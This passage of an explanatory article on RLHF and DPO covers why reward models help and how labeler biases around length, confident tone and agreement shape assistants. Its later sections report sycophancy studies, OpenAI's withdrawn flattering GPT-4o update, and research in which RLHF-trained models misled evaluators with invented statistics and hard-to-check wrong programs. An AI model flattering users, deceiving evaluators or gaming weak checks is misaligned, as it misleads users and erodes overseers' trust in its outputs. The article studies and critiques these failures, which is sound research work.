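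RLHF and DPO provably reach the same result under ideal conditions. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, the SFT model is equally likely to write either, and labelers choose A 73% of the time. A reward model learns to score A one point above B. With the penalty strength β set to 1, the best assistant for those scores writes A 73% of the time. With the same β, DPO changes the assistant's probabilities until they imply the same one-point gap, so the assistant also writes A 73% of the time.

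The theorem extends this to any number of prompts and answers. It assumes that the reward model and the assistant can represent the same scores, and that training always finds the best solution. It holds for any number of comparisons, whichever answers they cover.

### An experiment that contradicts the theorem

Swamy and colleagues then ran an experiment that matched these conditions as closely as they could. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The reward model and the assistant started from the same SFT model and trained on the same comparisons. The reward model differed from the assistant only in its final layer, which produced a score.

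They also used DPO for both methods, so that a difference between DPO and PPO couldn't explain the result. In the online version, the assistant wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new pair for DPO. All the training settings were the same.

The online method still did better, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its win rate stayed 10 to 12 points ahead when the researchers varied the number of human comparisons. Online training also further improved an assistant that had finished offline training, without any new human data. The reward model had evidently learned something from the comparisons that the assistant had not.

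Extra training doesn't explain the online method's advantage, because the method took no more training steps from the same starting point. Exploiting GPT-4o's preferences doesn't fully explain it either, because the online method also did better on the mathematical objective that both methods are meant to optimise.

### Explanations that weren't enough

The reward model that labels the current assistant's answers was trained only on the old comparisons. So even if those answers are more useful for training, that doesn't explain where the improvement comes from. In principle, a developer with a reward model and unlimited computation could find the best assistant without sampling from it.

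Offline methods are also worse at keeping the assistant close to the SFT model when the comparisons cover only some of the answers it might write. The researchers accept that this contributes to the gap, but in earlier studies, adding DPO's missing penalty for moving away from the SFT model closed only part of it, and some offline methods do well without any such penalty. Both versions in this experiment used the same penalty.

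Another possibility is that extra samples make the best assistant easier to find, even if they add no information. Filling in more squares of a sudoku makes it easier to solve in the same way, although the original squares already determined the solution. If so, more samples should help more. But when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts used for online training, the win rate barely changed.

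Reward models might also be better at learning from varied data, such as the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many different models. But when the researchers replaced those comparisons with pairs from the SFT model alone, labelled by GPT-4o, online training still improved the assistant that had finished offline training.

The last explanation is that reward models are better at judging unfamiliar answers, which turned out to be true. When the researchers picked the best of many new summaries, they got better ones using a reward model's scores than using the scores implied by an assistant. But the reward models were also more accurate on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, so something else must have made those comparisons easier for them to learn.

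Swamy and colleagues argue only that none of these explanations accounts for the whole gap. Several of them probably account for part of it.

### A simple scorer and a complicated writer

Their own proposal is that a good scoring rule is often simpler than the behaviour needed to score well, and that neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples. In their example of a maze, a model can recognise a good route once it learns that the route should reach the exit without passing through a wall, but to produce one it needs to know which way to turn at every point.

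Similarly, a reward model scores a summary after it is finished, but an assistant has to give each word a probability before the rest is written. That probability should reflect how good the summaries that could follow are. DPO derives its scores from these word-by-word probabilities, so an assistant trained with DPO has to learn the more complicated task from the start.

RLHF first uses the limited human data to find a simple scoring rule, then uses computation to find an assistant that does well by that rule. This narrows the search to assistants that are best for some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all assistants. The theorem holds if training finds the best solution from the full range of possibilities with both methods. In practice, RLHF tends towards simple scoring rules, while DPO tends towards simple assistants.

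Some evidence supports the idea that judging answers is easier than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the assistant was almost as good at picking the best summary as one the assistant's size, and a much larger one was no better. So judging these summaries doesn't seem to need a very large model.

The researchers also tested tasks where their explanation predicts no gap. They asked for summaries of only two words, so that writing involved almost no planning. Online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a formula that measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary in the same order. A scorer then has to know the reference, and a model that knows the reference can copy it, so writing is no harder than scoring. Online training didn't help there, although another round of offline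 training helped slightly.

These are good tests because the explanation could have failed them. The results don't prove it, since a two-word summary also leaves less room for improvement, and a reward model may be bad at learning ROUGE-L for other reasons. The explanation also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough human comparisons, and the researchers saw no sign of this in their data. All the experiments used summarization and fairly small models.

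The result is about how models learn, not how people label. Both methods received every comparison, so the result doesn't depend on whether people find judging easier than writing. In several of the tests, GPT-4o or a formula made the choices. This explanation could be right even if people don't judge better than they write, and it could be wrong even if they do. A developer can benefit from both effects, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

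### Do demonstrations teach a model to make things up?

In a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave another reason to train on more than demonstrations. He argued that imitation can teach a model to state things it doesn't know. Suppose a demonstration names the director of a little-known film. If the base model already knows the name, it learns to answer from what it knows. Otherwise, it learns to make up a plausible name.

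The right demonstration depends on what the model knows, which the labeler usually can't tell. Writing "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem, because if the model does know the answer, it learns to withhold it.

Reinforcement learning can avoid this because it scores the model's own answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. The model then scores best on average by answering only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. If its internal state reflects that chance, training can teach the model to use it. But someone has to notice the wrong answers, and the penalty has to be about the right size, which a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't guarantee.

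Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the first half of this argument. They finetuned a model on factual questions and varied how many it could already answer correctly. The model learned new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it had previously answered correctly. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm.

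This supports Schulman's concern about demonstrations that contain new facts. It also suggests that the number of epochs matters, which is relevant to InstructGPT because OpenAI trained its SFT models for 16. But Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether training on comparisons would have repaired the damage.

The figures OpenAI published with InstructGPT in 2022 include a comparison with the SFT model.

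| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up information in tasks based on a given text | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

On tasks such as summarization, the SFT model made things up less than half as often as InstructGPT. That is the opposite of what a simple version of Schulman's argument would predict. (The InstructGPT paper gives its rate as 21%, possibly because it combines models of different sizes.)

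However, this isn't a direct test of his argument, which is about facts a model has to remember. In these tasks, the facts are in the prompt, so a labeler who summarises them correctly never teaches the model to guess. Length may also explain some of the difference. The demonstrations were mostly very short, and a short summary is less likely to contain made-up details. In a separate test on toxic text, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model produced very short or degenerate responses. If labelers preferred fuller summaries, training on their choices could have made InstructGPT's summaries longer and so more likely to include made-up details.

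TruthfulQA is closer to what Schulman had in mind, because the model has to answer from memory. Its questions invite common misconceptions, and a good answer is both true and informative. The SFT model did no better than GPT-3, while InstructGPT scored about twice as high as either. When the models were told to say "I have no comment" if they weren't certain, InstructGPT tended to give that reply, while GPT-3 more often stated something false with confidence.

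But a model that repeats a common misconception may not lack the relevant knowledge. It may have read both the myth and the correction, and need only learn which one to repeat. To test Schulman's argument properly, researchers would have to find out which facts a model knows, train copies of it on demonstrations or comparisons about the same questions, and count how often each copy guesses when it doesn't know. The InstructGPT figures don't come from such a test. They show that training on comparisons can make a model invent information less often on one kind of task and more often on another.

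## When do comparisons reward the wrong answer?

A labeler who doesn't notice a made-up detail in a summary can't mark the summary down for it, and may even prefer that summary because it seems more complete. If this happened often, it could help explain why InstructGPT made things up more often than the SFT model on tasks such as summarization.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Labelers choose the answer that looks better in the time they have. Checking facts is slow, so they partly rely on what they can see at once, such as length, headings or a confident tone. The reward model is trained only on the text and the labeler's choice, which don't show whether a feature helped the labeler or misled them. Any feature that predicts the choice therefore raises the score, and reinforcement learning makes the assistant produce more of it.

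Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, labelers choose the more confident one 55% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, confidence adds 0.2 points to an answer's reward. If RLHF optimized its objective perfectly with InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it would multiply the odds of a confident answer over an equally good cautious one by $e^{0.2/0.02}$, or about 22,000. An SFT model that wrote confidently 1% of the time would become an assistant that did so more than 99% of the time.

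Real training stops well short of this ideal, and a confident tone is only one of the features that affect the reward. But nothing in the method prevents a slight preference among labelers from becoming a strong habit in the assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in the comparisons skews the reward and then changes the assistant's behaviour.

Agreement rates don't reveal a bias that labelers share, and a majority vote can make it worse. If a persuasive mistake leads 84% of labelers to choose the worse answer, a majority vote among three labelers will choose it 93% of the time. To find such a bias, a developer needs something to check the choices against, such as a known correct answer.

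### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, and Stack contains votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, and was told to be unhelpful, for example, when writing the worse one.

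| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens per answer, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the rise in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, normal reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

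For the third row, the researchers grouped answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, scores within a band hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement came from moving to longer answers. For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded the assistant for approaching a target length. This worked about as well as the reward model on all three datasets.

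Language models judged which answers won, and they may favour long answers themselves, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the SFT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the SFT model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to add description instead. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful. It is more worrying that a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did no better than the length formula.

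The preference for length was already much stronger in the reward model than in the data. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, but among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72. Even after training, the model's predictions were uncertain for most of the comparisons it had trained on. Its confident predictions usually favored the longer answer, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

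None of the remedies the researchers tried worked on every dataset. One balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this made the assistant's answers shorter than the SFT model's, and they still beat answers from normal PPO 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing, and on RLCD, the balanced reward model still strongly favoured long answers. Another remedy, subtracting a penalty for length from the score, made training fail on two of the three datasets.

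### Correcting for length when ranking models

The same preference can make a long-winded model look better in an evaluation than it is. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares a model's answers with a baseline's, had this problem, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the method predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then estimates a win rate that doesn't depend on length. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98.

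Votes on Chatbot Arena can also favour long answers, so matching its ranking doesn't prove that the bias is gone. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers.

Later in 2024, LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, added a correction of its own. It extends the Bradley-Terry formula to

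$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + \gamma \cdot s)$$

where *s* lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists, and γ gives the weight of each. The weights absorb the effect of style, and the remaining scores are meant to reflect substance. LMArena, as the site later called itself, reports that the ranking changed. It has since extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from 2025, also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

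These corrections can't distinguish length that helps the user from length that only impresses them. If a model's answers are longer because they are more thorough, the correction may rank the model lower than it deserves. The corrections also apply only to rankings, so a developer who trains on the original votes still rewards style.

### A confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In hidden instructions, they asked the models to write some answers authoritatively and others as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowd workers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

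| Hidden instruction about confidence | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so the difference they found between tones could be due to chance. It could also be because cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims. But even if all the answers were equally accurate, the crowd workers would have been about three times as likely to report an error in a cautious answer as in a confident one.

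A separate group scored the answers for overall quality, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. This doesn't show that sounding assertive raised the scores, because good answers may also sound more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, a refusal lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did. An assistant that guesses confidently would therefore tend to score better than one that declines to answer.

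The evidence about RLHF itself is weaker. Llama 2 Chat, the only model in the study known to have been trained with on-policy RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to seek a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for it. After an assistant answered a question correctly, the researchers replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

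To see whether people's choices encouraged this, the researchers used GPT-4 to label 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data. The labels covered 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A simple statistical model predicted people's choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, and more truthful answers were also more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but a preference of that size is enough for the amplification calculated above.

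The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. They used the reward model for Claude 2 to compare a persuasive answer agreeing with the user against answers correcting the mistake. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually beat the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer won 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred corrections with explanations, but less reliably when the misconception was harder.

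This was a demanding test. For each misconception, the researchers had used another reward model to choose the agreeing answer from 4,096 samples, while people had written the bare corrections. The crowd workers weren't allowed to look anything up. But they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who does would probably find it even harder to choose the correction.

Favoring answers the reward model scored highly didn't always make sycophancy worse. Using the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers made assistants less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat their mistake. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so pretraining or supervised finetuning must have contributed.

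*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version did so to some extent. That includes versions that had only had supervised finetuning, so comparisons can't be the only cause. When the user named an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

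Post-training can also reduce sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta made from the same base model with newer post-training. The newer model agreed with false claims about a tenth as often. In the same study, Zephyr 7B, made by applying DPO to a Mistral model, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as that model. The effect of post-training therefore seems to depend on the data and the details of the training method.

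In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticize studies of sycophancy for not measuring how people perceive the answers. An assistant can reasonably change its answer when a user objects, because the user may know something the assistant doesn't. This criticism matters less when the assistant gives up a correct answer for a false one.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

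On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes users' feedback probably added to the problem, because it can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data. Other changes, such as how the model used its memory of a user, may also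 have contributed.

A thumbs-up rates one answer, so this case isn't direct evidence against comparisons. But before the release, OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users, using measures that included side-by-side comparisons. These users seemed to like it, and the company's other tests of behaviour generally looked good, though some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

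Users usually judge an answer soon after reading it, before they can tell whether the advice was good. If someone asks whether to quit their job, an enthusiastic reply may please them today but seem like bad advice in six months. Testing OpenAI's update on more users over the same few days wouldn't have fixed this. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before release and let expert testers' doubts block a launch even when users' responses looked good.

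### Wrong answers that persuade

The errors in these cases might persist simply because labelers fail to punish them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known correct answers to test whether training could also make errors harder to spot.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs for difficult problems. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

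The researchers used PPO to train two versions of the first model, one with a reward model based on evaluations of similar arguments and the other with a reward model based on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

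| Task and reward | Rise in approval after RLHF, in percentage points | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers in all three cases, but the models hardly became more accurate. Accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points in the version trained on Chatbot Arena votes, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of mistakes can't explain the rise.

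After RLHF, the models' wrong answers were more convincing. The first model argued more consistently for its choice and invented more plausible evidence. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator tried. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3%, and its error was easier to find.

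When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Does the finding hold up?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and experiments behind these results. They argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit, and that this may explain much of what Wen and colleagues found. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute the general idea that training a model on people's approval gives it an incentive to mislead them.

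This considerably weakens the study as evidence about normal RLHF. The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model's answers as its training progresses, since the evaluators approved more of the wrong answers. It is less clear that a standard training recipe would produce such a model, though a single corrected experiment can't rule it out, especially with small models.

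*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the highest rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and statements that were true but misleading. This supports the idea that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls. But it doesn't replicate the disputed result, because the disputed study measured how often people misjudged whether an answer was correct.

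### More time, better tools and experts

A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes couldn't read it all. The people who wrote the answer key for the same questions had no time limit. Giving every labeler that much time would probably reduce errors, but it would also make each judgement several times as expensive. Giving them slightly more time may not help. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, but still misjudged them more often.

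Letting labelers look things up isn't enough either. Hosking and colleagues told their crowd workers to check facts using Google or Wikipedia, but the workers missed most of the errors. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and usually more than £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes checking both answers for several kinds of error. A developer that wants labelers to check facts has to pay for the time this takes.

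Experts can recognise some mistakes without looking anything up. In machine translation, professional translators who marked every error ranked the systems quite differently from crowd workers. But the students who judged the trained model's programs also had relevant skills, and they were wrong almost half the time. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Hosking and colleagues tested whether more expert evaluators would have judged the same answers more accurately, so we don't know how much expertise would help.

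### Separate questions and written criteria

A developer can ask labelers about accuracy separately, so that an answer's tone has less influence on whether they think it is true. But one person may struggle to keep the two judgements apart. Hosking and colleagues showed some workers a request paired with an answer to a different request. The workers rightly called these answers irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the mismatch didn't make the answers less accurate. Having a second person check individual claims without seeing the rest of the answer would probably work better.

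A list of things to check changes people's judgements. In the same study, workers who looked for specific errors before scoring an answer gave overall scores that depended more on those errors. Labelers may also pay less attention to problems the list leaves out.

General criteria such as "the answer is accurate" still require the labeler to know the facts. Criteria written for a single prompt can supply those facts. For the question about yellowing basil, an expert could write that a good answer mentions overwatering and says basil needs six to eight hours of sun a day. A labeler who knows nothing about basil could then catch the answer that says ten hours. OpenAI's HealthBench uses criteria of this kind, written by doctors for each conversation. An expert writes the criteria once, and people or models can then use them to judge any number of answers to that prompt. The assistant may still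 learn to satisfy the criteria while neglecting everything else, so the criteria work best when experts can list most of what matters in advance.

A developer can also give instructions to the reward model. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The Claude 2 reward model then chose more truthful answers, without any new training data. It had evidently learned more about which answers were true than its normal scores reflected.

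### Critiques written by models

A model can also point out possible flaws for the labeler to check. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that others had written to mislead. Wen and colleagues point out that most work on helping evaluators has not included a test on deliberately misleading text.

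OpenAI extended this idea to programs in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained with RLHF to write critiques. For part of its training data, labelers inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find. On programs with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than the reviewers did.

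CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. A labeler who believes such a report may reject a correct program. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones, so they evidently rejected some of its mistakes. But developers also train critics partly on people's preferences, so a convincing description of an imaginary bug could win a comparison, just as other persuasive mistakes can. This is less of a risk when the labeler can run the program and see whether it fails.

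### Where programs have replaced labelers

Developers don't need people to choose the better answer when they use verifiable rewards, as in the training of Tülu 3 and R1. This works for maths problems with a known solution, programs that can be tested, and precise instructions such as a word limit or a required format. A wrong result fails the check however confident or long the answer is, but a program that checks only the final result can't detect a bad explanation.

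Automatic checks can also reward the wrong answer if they are too weak. The programming model that misled evaluators was rewarded based on only two easy tests. Training on the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, produced more accurate programs. Developers can add tests when they find a gap, and a program can run thousands of them, whereas a labeler would slow down and lose concentration.

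Many requests have no result that a program can check. A letter of condolence has no single correct answer, and advice about a job offer depends partly on what the user wants. For these requests, developers still rely mainly on comparisons or on criteria that a person or model has to apply. An answer about medication can be partly checked. Someone can compare the dose with a reference, but still has to judge whether the explanation is clear and suitably cautious.
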